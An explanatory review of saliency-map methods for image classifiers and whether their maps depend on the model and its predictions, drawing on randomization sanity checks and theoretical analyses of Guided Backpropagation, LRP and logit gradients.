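# Do Saliency Maps Depend on the Predictions They Explain?

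## What a saliency map is and what it could depend on

A saliency map, also called an attribution map or sensitivity map, assigns each pixel of an image, or each feature of some other input, a score meant to show how much it mattered to a machine-learning model's output. For a photograph, the map usually looks like a faint copy of the image, brighter where the scores are high. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, imagined a doctor using such a map to see which part of a scan led a network to its recommendation, and developers using one to find faults in a model. Both uses assume that the map depends on the prediction it accompanies, which researchers have disputed since 2018.

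Most of the models in the dispute are image classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$ and assigns it to one class from a fixed list, say dog, cat or bird. To do so it computes a number for each class $c$, the class score or logit $S_c(x)$, and picks the class with the highest one. A further step, softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$P_c(x) = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}$$

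Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for dog, cat and bird become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. "Prediction" can mean the most probable class or the whole list of probabilities. The difference matters because the probabilities can change a lot while the most probable class stays the same. In both senses, the prediction is the model's output on one input, whereas the model function is the rule that maps every possible input to its output.

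Most saliency methods start from the logit, the class's score before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The probability of "dog" can rise because the score for "cat" fell, even if the score for "dog" didn't change. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* for using logits to generate images typical of a class, and they also used logits for their saliency maps.

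### Six ways to compute a map

The plainest map is the gradient:

$$M_c(x)=\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Each entry in a gradient saliency map is the rate at which the class score changes when one pixel changes and the rest stay fixed. Simonyan and colleagues started from a linear model, where the score is $w^\top x + b$ and the size of each weight in $w$ shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. Backpropagation computes the whole map in one pass, using the chain rule to carry derivatives from the output back through the layers.

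Gradient times input multiplies that map by the image itself, pixel by pixel:

$$x \odot \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

In a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the input gives each feature's contribution to the score, $x_i w_i$, as Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) note in *SmoothGrad*. But they also note that a sharp edge in the photograph can appear in the map even where the gradient has no edge, and that a pixel with value 0 can never be highlighted. If 0 stands for black and a model correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will not highlight the ball.

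Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, adds up the gradient along a straight line from a neutral starting input, the baseline $x'$, to the image $x$, and scales the total for each pixel by how far that pixel has moved:

$$z(t)=(1-t)\,x'+t\,x,\qquad \mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \partial_i F\big(z(t)\big)\,dt$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, $z(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way along the line, and $\partial_i F$ is the slope of the output with respect to pixel $i$. The usual baseline for images is a black image. The method addresses a weakness of the plain gradient. Take the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(1-x,\,0)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, even though moving $x$ there from the baseline $x'=0$ raises the output by 1. Integrated Gradients gives $x$ a score of 1. In general, the scores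 add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness.

SmoothGrad averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the image:

$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_j),\qquad \varepsilon_j\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that gradients can differ sharply between images that look identical to a person, so they proposed averaging them over noisy copies of the image to get a steadier quantity. They thought the maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that this average estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the model function, as long as the gradients keep their signs.

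Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. Many networks contain ReLU units, which let positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the backward signal wherever the unit was off. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, also block it wherever the signal itself is negative:

$$R^{l} = \mathbf{1}[R^{l+1}>0]\;\mathbf{1}[f^{l}>0]\;R^{l+1}$$

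In this formula, $f^l$ is the activation in the forward pass and $R^{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above. The map therefore keeps only evidence that raises the chosen unit's activation at every step. The map is crisp, but Springenberg and colleagues themselves state that it is not a true gradient.

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, works from the last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids $A^k$ that each register some visual pattern at each location. It weights every grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the grids up and keeps the positive part:

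$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad \text{map}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

$Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The result is a blurry patch over the regions that raised the score. Multiplying it by a Guided Backpropagation map gives Guided Grad-CAM, which has finer detail.

### One example by hand

Suppose a model computes $f = 3a + 5b$ from two input features, $a$ and $b$. For the input $a = 1$, $b = 0$, the output is 3. The gradient is $(3, 5)$, because the output rises by three times any small increase in $a$ and by five times any small increase in $b$.

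For Integrated Gradients, we use the baseline $a=0$, $b=0$. Along the line from the baseline to the input, the slope with respect to $a$ is always 3 and $a$ changes by 1, so its score is $1 \times 3 = 3$. The slope with respect to $b$ is always 5, but $b$ does not change, so its score is $0 \times 5 = 0$. The map is $(3, 0)$, and its scores sum to the output's increase from 0 to 3, as completeness requires.

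The gradient map makes $b$ the most important feature and the Integrated Gradients map makes it irrelevant, but both are correct because they measure different things. The gradient measures how sensitive the model is to $b$, while Integrated Gradients measures how much $b$ contributed to this output compared with the baseline. With the baseline $a=0$, $b=1$, the Integrated Gradients map would instead be $(3, -5)$. Gradient times input gives the same map as Integrated Gradients with the original baseline. SmoothGrad gives the same map as the gradient, because the slope is the same everywhere and adding noise to the input doesn't change it. Guided Backpropagation needs ReLUs and Grad-CAM needs convolutional layers, so neither applies to this model.

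Small changes to the example show what each map responds to. The baseline stays at zero throughout.

| Model | Input (a, b) | Output | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + 5b | (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 5) | (3, 0) |
| 3a + 7b | (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 7) | (3, 0) |
| 3a + 5b + 10 | (1, 0) | 13 | (3, 5) | (3, 0) |
| 3a + 5b | (0, 0.6) | 3 | (3, 5) | (0, 3) |

Raising the weight on $b$ changes the gradient but not the output. Adding a constant 10 to the model more than quadruples the output but changes neither map. Moving to another input with the same output completely changes the Integrated Gradients map. Both methods would therefore fail a test that required a map to change exactly when the output does, even on a model this easy to understand.

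### Four things a map might depend on

People who ask whether a map depends on the prediction may mean the model's output on a particular input, or they may mean the model function. The output is the function's value at that input, and the gradient is its slope there. Two functions can have the same value at a point but different slopes, which is how the first two rows of the table can share an output and have different gradients.

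This kind of dependence can be useful. *Grad-CAM: Why did you say that?* (2016) reports a user study in which untrained people used Guided Grad-CAM maps to tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when the two made identical predictions. They could not have done this if the maps had depended only on the networks' outputs.

Sundararajan and colleagues require that a saliency map depend only on the function a network computes. Under this requirement, which they call implementation invariance, two networks that give equal outputs on all inputs must get the same map, even if their internals differ. The gradient and Integrated Gradients satisfy it. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation use internal layers, so they can in principle produce different maps for two networks that compute the same function.

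A saliency map could also depend on the labels the model was trained on. If someone shuffles the labels of a training set, so that pictures of dogs are labelled "cat" about half the time, a network can still memorise them, but it learns a function that has little to do with dogs. One might want the map to reveal that. Labels affect the map only through the weights, so a method that does not depend on the weights cannot depend on the labels either. The converse does not hold, because two training runs on the same labels from different random starting weights generally produce somewhat different functions, and their maps can differ even though the labels are the same.

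Finally, a map might depend on the input image alone. The pure case is an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model or training data. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared its output with several saliency maps and found some of them strikingly similar. A map that neatly traces a bird's outline is therefore weak evidence about the network, though the similarity doesn't prove that the map ignores the model, since a model may rely on edges. Maps from methods that multiply by the input are especially hard to judge by eye because they partly show the photograph itself.

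A saliency map can have several of these dependences at once. Gradient times input depends on both the image and the function because it multiplies the image by the function's gradient. How much each affects what the viewer sees varies from one image to the next.

### What "depends on" means

"Depends on" is causal language, and some later arguments rely on its details. Suppose someone with a headache wants to read in the evening and is deciding whether to take a painkiller. The pill is a possible cause, and the number of pages read is the outcome. An intervention sets the cause from outside, for example by letting a coin toss decide whether the person takes the pill. The treatment effect is the difference in the outcome between the two settings. If the person would read 30 pages with the pill and 20 without, the effect is 10 pages. Comparing people who chose to take a painkiller with people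 who didn't could give the wrong answer, because most of those who took one already had headaches.

Now suppose the pill also makes people drowsy. Relieving the headache adds 15 pages, and drowsiness takes away 5. If the headache is the intermediate variable, the 15 pages gained are the indirect effect, which passes through the headache, and the 5 pages lost are the direct effect, which bypasses it. The loss is "direct" only relative to the chosen intermediate variable, because drowsiness is also an intermediate step.

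*On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (Karimi, Muandet and colleagues, 2023) applies this scheme to saliency maps. Hyperparameters, the choices an engineer makes before training, such as the learning rate, take the place of the pill. The prediction replaces the headache, and the map replaces the pages read. Changing the learning rate might alter the map by changing the prediction, or by some other route. With enough computing power, an engineer can train the same network under both settings and compare the results, whereas a patient can't both take and not take a pill on the same evening.

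The prediction enters the gradient formula explicitly only through the class $c$. Researchers usually compute the map for the predicted class, so when that class changes from cat to dog, they differentiate a different score. Integrated Gradients has another link to the prediction, since its attributions must add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline. Otherwise, the prediction and the map change together because both come from the same function.

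The discussion so far concerns whether changing the model, or its prediction, changes the map. A user of a map often has a different question, which is whether changing the highlighted features changes the prediction. The user can test this by keeping the model fixed and altering the image, for instance by blanking out the bright region and running the model again. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes only. In the flat function above, the gradient at $x=2$ is 0, yet setting $x$ to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0.

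The two questions can have opposite answers. A map that always marks the centre of the picture would never change when the model changes, but blanking out the centre would often change the prediction, because photographers tend to put their subjects there. Conversely, Karimi and colleagues use an artificial explanation that equals the prediction, so it always changes with the prediction but highlights no features.

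### Three views

One view is that some widely used saliency maps depend so little on the model or its prediction that a convincing map is poor evidence of what the model did. Adebayo and colleagues hold this view about particular methods, based on their 2018 randomization tests. After a causal study of 30,000 trained networks, Karimi and colleagues concluded that such maps depend little on the prediction.

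Others think the link between maps and predictions is real but bad tests fail to show it. Two very different models may rely on the same conspicuous part of an image, and if so, good maps for both will look alike. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld raise this objection to the randomization tests and attribute the results partly to the choice of tasks.

One could also hold that "the link" names several relations, and that a map can have one and lack another, as the gradient of $3a + 5b$ does. Sarpong and Commey argue something close to this: attribution methods with different assumptions answer different questions, so two maps can disagree without either being wrong.

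## The view that some maps barely depend on the model

A trained network and an untrained one can have the same layers and connections and differ only in their weights, which hold everything the trained network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues based their 2018 tests on this fact. If a saliency map explains what a network learned, then erasing what it learned should change the map. If the map stays the same, its pattern must come from somewhere else, such as the image.

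### How to destroy what a network learned

Cascading randomization replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the top down. The experimenter first randomizes the layer that computes the logits and recomputes the saliency map for the same image. The experimenter then does the same for each layer below in turn, until all the weights are random. The predictions are already worthless after the first step, because random weights now compute the class scores from the network's internal patterns.

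Independent randomization replaces the weights of one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights everywhere else, so it shows which layers a map relies on. The cascade can't show this for the lower layers, because all the layers above them are already random when it reaches them.

The label test shuffles the training labels instead. Adebayo and colleagues trained a new network on the shuffled labels until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of them. This network did no better than chance on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

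For photographs, they used Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random values in 17 stages. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes), they also trained a small convolutional network and a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit of the layer below. They ran the label test only on these two datasets. The results were the same whether the random weights came from a truncated bell curve or a uniform distribution.

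Adebayo and colleagues looked at the maps and also compared them by four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation with signs puts the pixels in order of score and asks how well the two orders agree.
- Spearman rank correlation of absolute values does the same after dropping the minus signs.
- The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of the two maps.
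- The HOG measure records the direction of the edges in each patch, as a histogram of oriented gradients, and correlates the histograms.

They preferred rank correlation because people use a map mainly for its ranking of the parts of the input, as four of them wrote in a companion paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They applied SSIM and HOG only to ImageNet because those two measures suit natural images. When they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, all four measures were close to 0.

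The correlation between two maps can depend on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the pixel scores. Suppose three pixels score 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 before randomization and −0.9, −0.1 and 0.5 after it. Ignoring the signs leaves the order of the pixels unchanged and gives a correlation of 1, while keeping them reverses the order and gives a correlation of −1.

### Which maps changed

In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) notes that only two of the tested methods, the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, fully passed. Randomizing either the weights or the labels changed their maps.

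Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed both tests. Their maps barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in the network's upper layers, and the label test did not visibly change them either. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues gave completely random weights to an Inception v4 network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and found the new Guided Backpropagation map virtually indistinguishable from the old one. Guided Grad-CAM has the same fault because it gets its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) gives a mathematical reason for the behaviour.

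Integrated Gradients and gradient times input are harder to classify. After randomization, their maps still showed the object's outline, but the signs of the scores had changed at random. The correlation between the original and randomized maps therefore fell sharply for signed scores but stayed much higher for absolute values. A viewer who looks only at brightness would notice little change, but one who uses the signs to see which pixels counted for or against the class would get a different answer.

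The outline survives because these methods multiply by the input, or by its difference from the baseline. For example, a row of five pixels from an MNIST digit, black except for two in the middle, might have the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. Multiplying it by a "gradient" of pure noise, such as 0.3, −1.2, 0.8, −0.4, 0.5, gives 0, 0, 0.8, −0.4, 0, which still marks the pen stroke. Different noise could change the size and sign of the two nonzero values, but they would still mark the stroke. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports this effect in a network that had learned shuffled MNIST labels to above 98 per cent accuracy, where the gradient-times-input map still showed a handwritten 3. A variant in which the classes compete for each pixel removed the digit.

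### Edges without learning

Adebayo and colleagues suggested that a failing method might be doing something like edge detection, which involves no model. When they multiplied a photograph by an edge detector's output, the result looked much like the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps. They warned that viewers are prone to confirmation bias here, because a bird's edges are where they would expect a bird classifier to look.

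They also showed how a network can mark edges without having learned to. Their example slides a single 3×3 filter $w$ over the image $x$, passes the results through ReLUs and adds them up. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the unit at position $(i,j)$ is on and 0 where it is off. Then the gradient of the output $l$ is

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

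With the filter fixed, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are on. In an evenly coloured region they are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout. Near an edge only some are on, so the gradient differs.

A one-dimensional version uses a row of pixels with brightness 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5 and a filter of −1, 3, −1 that was not learned from data. Every unit is on except the one at the fourth pixel, just before the jump, where the filter gives −1 + 3 − 5 = −3. The gradient from the second pixel to the seventh is then 1, 2, −2, 2, 1, 1, which differs from 1 only around the jump.

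The calculation shows that the convolutional structure can put edges into a map before any training, and Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen when convolutional layers are stacked. The calculation doesn't show that a map with visible edges is independent of the weights, because it applies to the plain gradient, which passed the tests. A filter of 1, 1, 1, for example, would leave every unit on and the gradient flat.

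### What a failed test rules out

Adebayo and colleagues argue that a map can't help anyone debug a network's learned weights if it stays the same when those weights are replaced with random ones. Suppose a developer suspects that a network has learned to recognise huskies by the snow behind them. Such a map would be the same whether or not the network had learned about snow, so she can't use it to check. By the same argument, a method that fails the label test can't explain the relation between images and labels that a network has learned.

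They allow that a map might still depend on the architecture, which affects how a network treats images even before training. Such a map could be useful where knowledge of the architecture is enough. They also present their work as a guide to testing new methods rather than a judgment on existing ones.

Passing the tests proves much less than failing them. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative. For example, a method could simply seed a random-number generator with the network's weights and display the output as a map. The map would change completely whenever the weights did, but the viewer would learn nothing from it. The gradient and Grad-CAM pass, which shows that their maps respond to the weights, but not that the bright pixels are the ones that mattered to the prediction.

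Medical researchers have relied on even weaker evidence. *LAYER* (2025) scores the tissue layers in images of people with low back pain. When its test gave the network random weights, the average size of the saliency scores dropped significantly. *LAYER* cites this drop as confirmation that the scores depend on learned weights. But if every score fell by half, the average would drop and the ranking of the layers would stay the same.

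### The same test on other models

An object detector classifies the objects in a picture and draws a box around each, and a map can explain either the class or the position of the box. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tested four methods (Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each) on three detectors, using 15 photographs. They judged the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the randomized detector's map looked like the output of an edge detector and whether its texture had changed. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, the Integrated Gradients methods scored 5 and the Guided Backpropagation methods only 1. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends more on the detector than on the method.

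This is partly because EfficientDet-D0 contains no ReLUs. Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, so the two are identical on this detector, and the plain gradient had also passed in 2018. The overall verdict is also unclear. According to the discussion of the results, every method passed because every map changed in some way, but according to the conclusion, only EfficientDet-D0 passed both tests. For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained an SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris with random class labels and distorted boxes. No method failed, though for some objects only the texture and intensity of the map differed. The study is poor evidence about any one method because it used so few images and such loose criteria, but it does give a reason to repeat the test on each new model.

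*FedXCrop* (2026) applied cascading randomization to a classifier of apple diseases, using 40 images. When only the final classification layer was randomized, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was 0.39 for Grad-CAM and 0.75 for SmoothGrad. The SmoothGrad correlation rose to 0.81 when the last block of features was also randomized, and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only with deeper randomization. The SmoothGrad map therefore stayed largely the same even after the network could no longer tell the diseases apart. *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails the test and that low-level image structure determines much of its map.

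Integrated Gradients and input times gradient did well in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which tested them on a weather model similar to Google DeepMind's GraphCast. The test replaced all the weights at once, using five sets of random numbers, and compared the maps for 100 forecasts, half of them chosen for their large errors. This result may not contradict the image results, because *GNN-VIEW* compared maps by correlating their scores and the rankings of those scores. On images, the signed scores had also lost their resemblance, though the outline of the object was still visible.

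### A near-perfect correlation in 2026

The clearest recent failure comes from a new method. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the score of a class and passes it back through the network, each unit dividing its share among the units below according to how much they contributed. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, first split a network $f$ into two networks without negative weights, $g$ and $h$, such that $f = g - h$. The split rests on an identity for the ReLU:

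$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)=\max(a,b)-b$$

The split network makes the same predictions as the original, and SplitLRP applies LRP to it. To test SplitLRP, Zimmermann and Loho replaced the weights in the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers. Those layers turn the image's features into class scores and hold about nine-tenths of the network's weights. The table gives the average similarity between the maps from before and after the weights were replaced.

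| Method | Signed rank correlation | HOG | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitLRP (four versions) | 0.999–1.000 | 0.994–0.998 | 0.45–0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.48 |
| Gradient | 0.416 | 0.188 | 0.35 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.082 | 0.313 | 0.62 |

The order of the pixels in the SplitLRP maps hardly changed. Deconvolution, an older method related to Guided Backpropagation, did equally badly. Zimmermann and Loho attribute this to the non-negative weights of the split network. Because nothing cancels, gradients grow enormously on their way down, and a change in the last layers makes almost no difference to the relevance that reaches the pixels. The rank correlations of their other new methods, SplitCAM and SplitGrad, run from about 0.10 to 0.73, and that of gradient times input is lower than all of them, which contradicts their claim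 that these two methods depend on the weights more strongly than all the older ones.

The columns also conflict on Integrated Gradients, which changed less than most versions of SplitLRP by SSIM but far more by rank correlation. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) found a similar conflict in a network that classifies medical images and produces its own map. After full randomization, the new and old maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests almost no change, but their rank correlation was negative and their brightest tenths overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative scores. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 0.9, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 but a rank correlation of −0.5.

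A saliency map can stay similar even when the calculation behind it changes. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a set of paths from the output to the pixels, each with a probability, and measures how much two such sets differ. After cascading randomization of an image classifier, the paths differed from the originals about as much as the paths of two entirely random networks differ from each other, but the maps still had a rank correlation of up to 0.45 with the originals. A map adds up all the paths that end at each pixel, so very different paths can produce similar maps.

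## What can be proved about maps and outputs

A randomization test shows how a map behaved on the networks tested. A proof can cover every network that meets its conditions and can explain why the map behaves as it does, but real networks may not meet those conditions. Four theoretical results bear on the link between maps and outputs, but none proves that saliency maps in general are independent of predictions.

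### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, began with a network that had learned nothing. It has a convolutional layer with $N$ filters, a ReLU, and a final layer that computes the logits. All the weights are independent random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. Each filter $w_i$ passes over every small patch $y_j$ of the image, and the logit of class $k$ is

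$$f_k(x)=\sum_i\sum_j V_{ij,k}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top y_j)$$

where $V_{ij,k}$ is the final layer's weight for filter $i$ at patch $j$.

The plain gradient for a patch adds up the filters that are on there, each multiplied by its final-layer weight. Those weights are negative as often as positive, so the filters mostly cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation throws away the negative final-layer weights, which stops the cancelling. A filter is on only if it points in roughly the same direction as the patch, so the filters that are on have an average that points along the patch itself:

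$$\mathbb E\big[w\,\mathbf 1[w^\top y>0]\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights. Guided Backpropagation therefore reproduces each patch at its original position, and together the patches make up the image.

Suppose a patch has two pixels with values $(1, 0)$. The network has two copies each of the filters $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$, $(-1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, one with a final-layer weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1. Only the filters that start with 1 are active on this patch. In the gradient, the two copies of each active filter cancel, giving $(0,0)$. Guided Backpropagation keeps only the copies with weight 1, and $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ add up to $(2,0)$, a brighter copy of the patch. For another class, whose final-layer weights have the opposite signs, the result is also $(2,0)$.

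DeconvNet, the older deconvolution method, also drops negative signals on the way back but ignores which units were on. In the example it adds one copy of each of the four filters and gets $(0,0)$, and in the random network it produces noise. With max-pooling, DeconvNet redraws the image too, though less cleanly. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest activation in each neighbourhood, and that unit is nearly always on, so the backward signal travels mostly through units that are on.

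The theorem needs many filters because it replaces a sum over filters with an average. For 3×3 colour filters, Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. The filters must also be small. In their experiments, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units reproduced a 64×64 image less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The last step of the proof also treats all patches as equally strong and ignores the image's borders.

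For trained networks, the argument is only approximate. Nie and colleagues argue that the convolutional layers of VGG-16 filter out patches without edges or other learned patterns, and that Guided Backpropagation displays what is left, whichever class it is meant to explain. They partly rely on two units in the first fully connected layer having very similar histograms of weights, which is weak support because units with the same histogram can have their large weights on entirely different inputs. Their experiments are more convincing. For 10,000 ImageNet images, they compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes, and the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps differed far less than the gradient maps did. When a tiny perturbation made VGG-16 classify a panda as a busby (a fur hat), the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

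The trained weights still affect the map. With random weights, VGG-16 gives a Guided Backpropagation map that contains every detail of the photograph. With trained weights, much of the background disappears. Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights layer by layer and found that this filtering comes from the convolutional layers, while training the fully connected layers makes almost no difference. So the random network's map is nearly independent of both the model function and the prediction. A trained network's map does depend on the model function, though it is nearly independent of the class.

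*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) objects that earlier theories of such maps describe known behaviour without predicting anything new. It defends the maps as pictures of the input information that went into a decision, rather than scores. The maps filter out the background, which fits this reading. But the information behind "panda" should differ from that behind "busby", and Guided Backpropagation produces nearly the same picture for both.

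### Why some methods lose the later layers

Guided Backpropagation is one of a family of methods that replace the gradient with a custom rule for the backward pass. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different reason why many of the others fail. Their proof concerns the $z^+$ rule, which Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and one common version of LRP all use. This rule counts only positive contributions when a unit $j$ divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units below it:

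$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{[w_{ji}h_i]^+}{\sum_k [w_{jk}h_k]^+}\,R_j$$

Here $h_i$ is the activation of lower unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight from it to unit $j$, and $[\cdot]^+$ sets negative numbers to zero. Passing relevance down one layer multiplies it by a matrix $Z_l$ with no negative entries. The saliency map is $Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_n v$, where $v$ is the relevance at the top, with the score of the chosen class in one position and zeros elsewhere.

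A product of many such matrices tends towards a matrix of rank 1, which has the form $c\,\gamma^\top$ for two fixed vectors. Multiplying it by any $v$ gives

$$(c\,\gamma^\top)\,v=(\gamma^\top v)\,c$$

Since $\gamma^\top v$ is a single number, every $v$ produces the same pattern $c$, and only its strength varies. Researchers usually rescale maps before displaying them, which removes this variation.

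Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit sends three quarters of its relevance to the unit directly below and one quarter to that unit's neighbour. One class starts with relevance $(1,0)$ and another with $(0,1)$. One layer down, these become $(0.75, 0.25)$ and $(0.25, 0.75)$. After three layers they are about $(0.56, 0.44)$ and $(0.44, 0.56)$, and after ten they agree to within about 0.001. Each layer mixes the two patterns, and because none of the numbers are negative, no later layer can increase the difference between them.

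A matrix with negative entries need not do this. The matrix with rows $(1,-1)$ and $(1,1)$ turns $(1,0)$ into $(1,1)$ and $(0,1)$ into $(-1,1)$. The two vectors stay at right angles however many layers apply this matrix. The matrices used to compute the ordinary gradient contain negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues say that the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM all avoid the problem.

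The theorem applies to an infinite sequence of matrices that approaches a limit, provided the limit has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Real networks have finitely many layers, so the influence of the later ones shrinks but need not vanish, though it can shrink fast. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, all columns pointed the same way after seven multiplications, to within the computer's precision. Fully connected layers meet the theorem's conditions. Convolutions with 1×1 filters converge only separately at each location, so the upper layers can still brighten or dim whole regions. Larger, overlapping filters spread the convergence across the image more slowly.

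For methods the proof doesn't cover, Sixt and colleagues relied mostly on measurement. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two unrelated random vectors, passed both down, and computed the cosine similarity of the results. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified rules reached at least 0.99. One version of LRP that heavily weights negative contributions converged less on VGG-16, but its maps were noisy.

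DeepLIFT was the only modified method that clearly did not converge. It propagates the differences between an image's activations and those of a reference input, and it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the missing negative numbers cause the convergence.

The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, because its extra ReLU means the backward pass is no longer a series of matrix multiplications. But Sixt and colleagues did confirm a bug in the code for the 2018 randomization tests that had kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical while the early layers were randomized. In their own tests, the Guided Backpropagation maps were still insensitive to the last layers. The bug and the layer-by-layer results of Nie and colleagues together suggest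 that the 2018 tests made Guided Backpropagation look more independent of the early weights than it is.

A map that loses information from the later layers also loses information about the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, LRP with the $z^+$ rule gave almost the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". Sixt and colleagues think few people noticed this problem because the images in standard datasets mostly show one object. They say it may do little harm in some applications, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local, low-level features already predict the diagnosis. Some later variants make the maps differ between classes. Contrastive LRP, for example, subtracts a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen one, but the lower layers still converge in the same way.

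The last layer, which decides the class, has almost no effect on the pattern, so the pattern is nearly independent of the prediction. This does not make it independent of the model function, because the early layers and the input together determine $c$.

### Same probabilities, different gradients

The plain gradient escapes both of these problems, but it has one of its own when researchers compute it from logits. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider what happens when someone adds the same function $g(x)$ to every logit:

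$$\frac{e^{f_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)+g(x)}}=\frac{e^{g(x)}\,e^{f_c(x)}}{e^{g(x)}\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}=P_c(x)$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged on every input, because the factor $e^{g(x)}$ cancels. But it also adds the gradient of $g$ to the gradient of each logit. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, we can choose $g$ to give a logit any gradient map at a given input.

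Take a model with two features, $a$ and $b$, and two classes with logits $2a$ and 0. Now add $5b$ to both.

| | Original model | With 5b added |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 2a and 0 | 2a + 5b and 5b |
| Gradient of the first logit | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| Probability of the first class at a = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gradient of that probability at a = 0 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

The probability of the first class is $P=e^{2a}/(e^{2a}+1)$ in both models, and its slope with respect to $a$ is $2P(1-P)$, which is 0.5 when $a=0$. Feature $b$ has no effect on any probability in either model, yet it is the most important feature by the logit gradient of the changed model.

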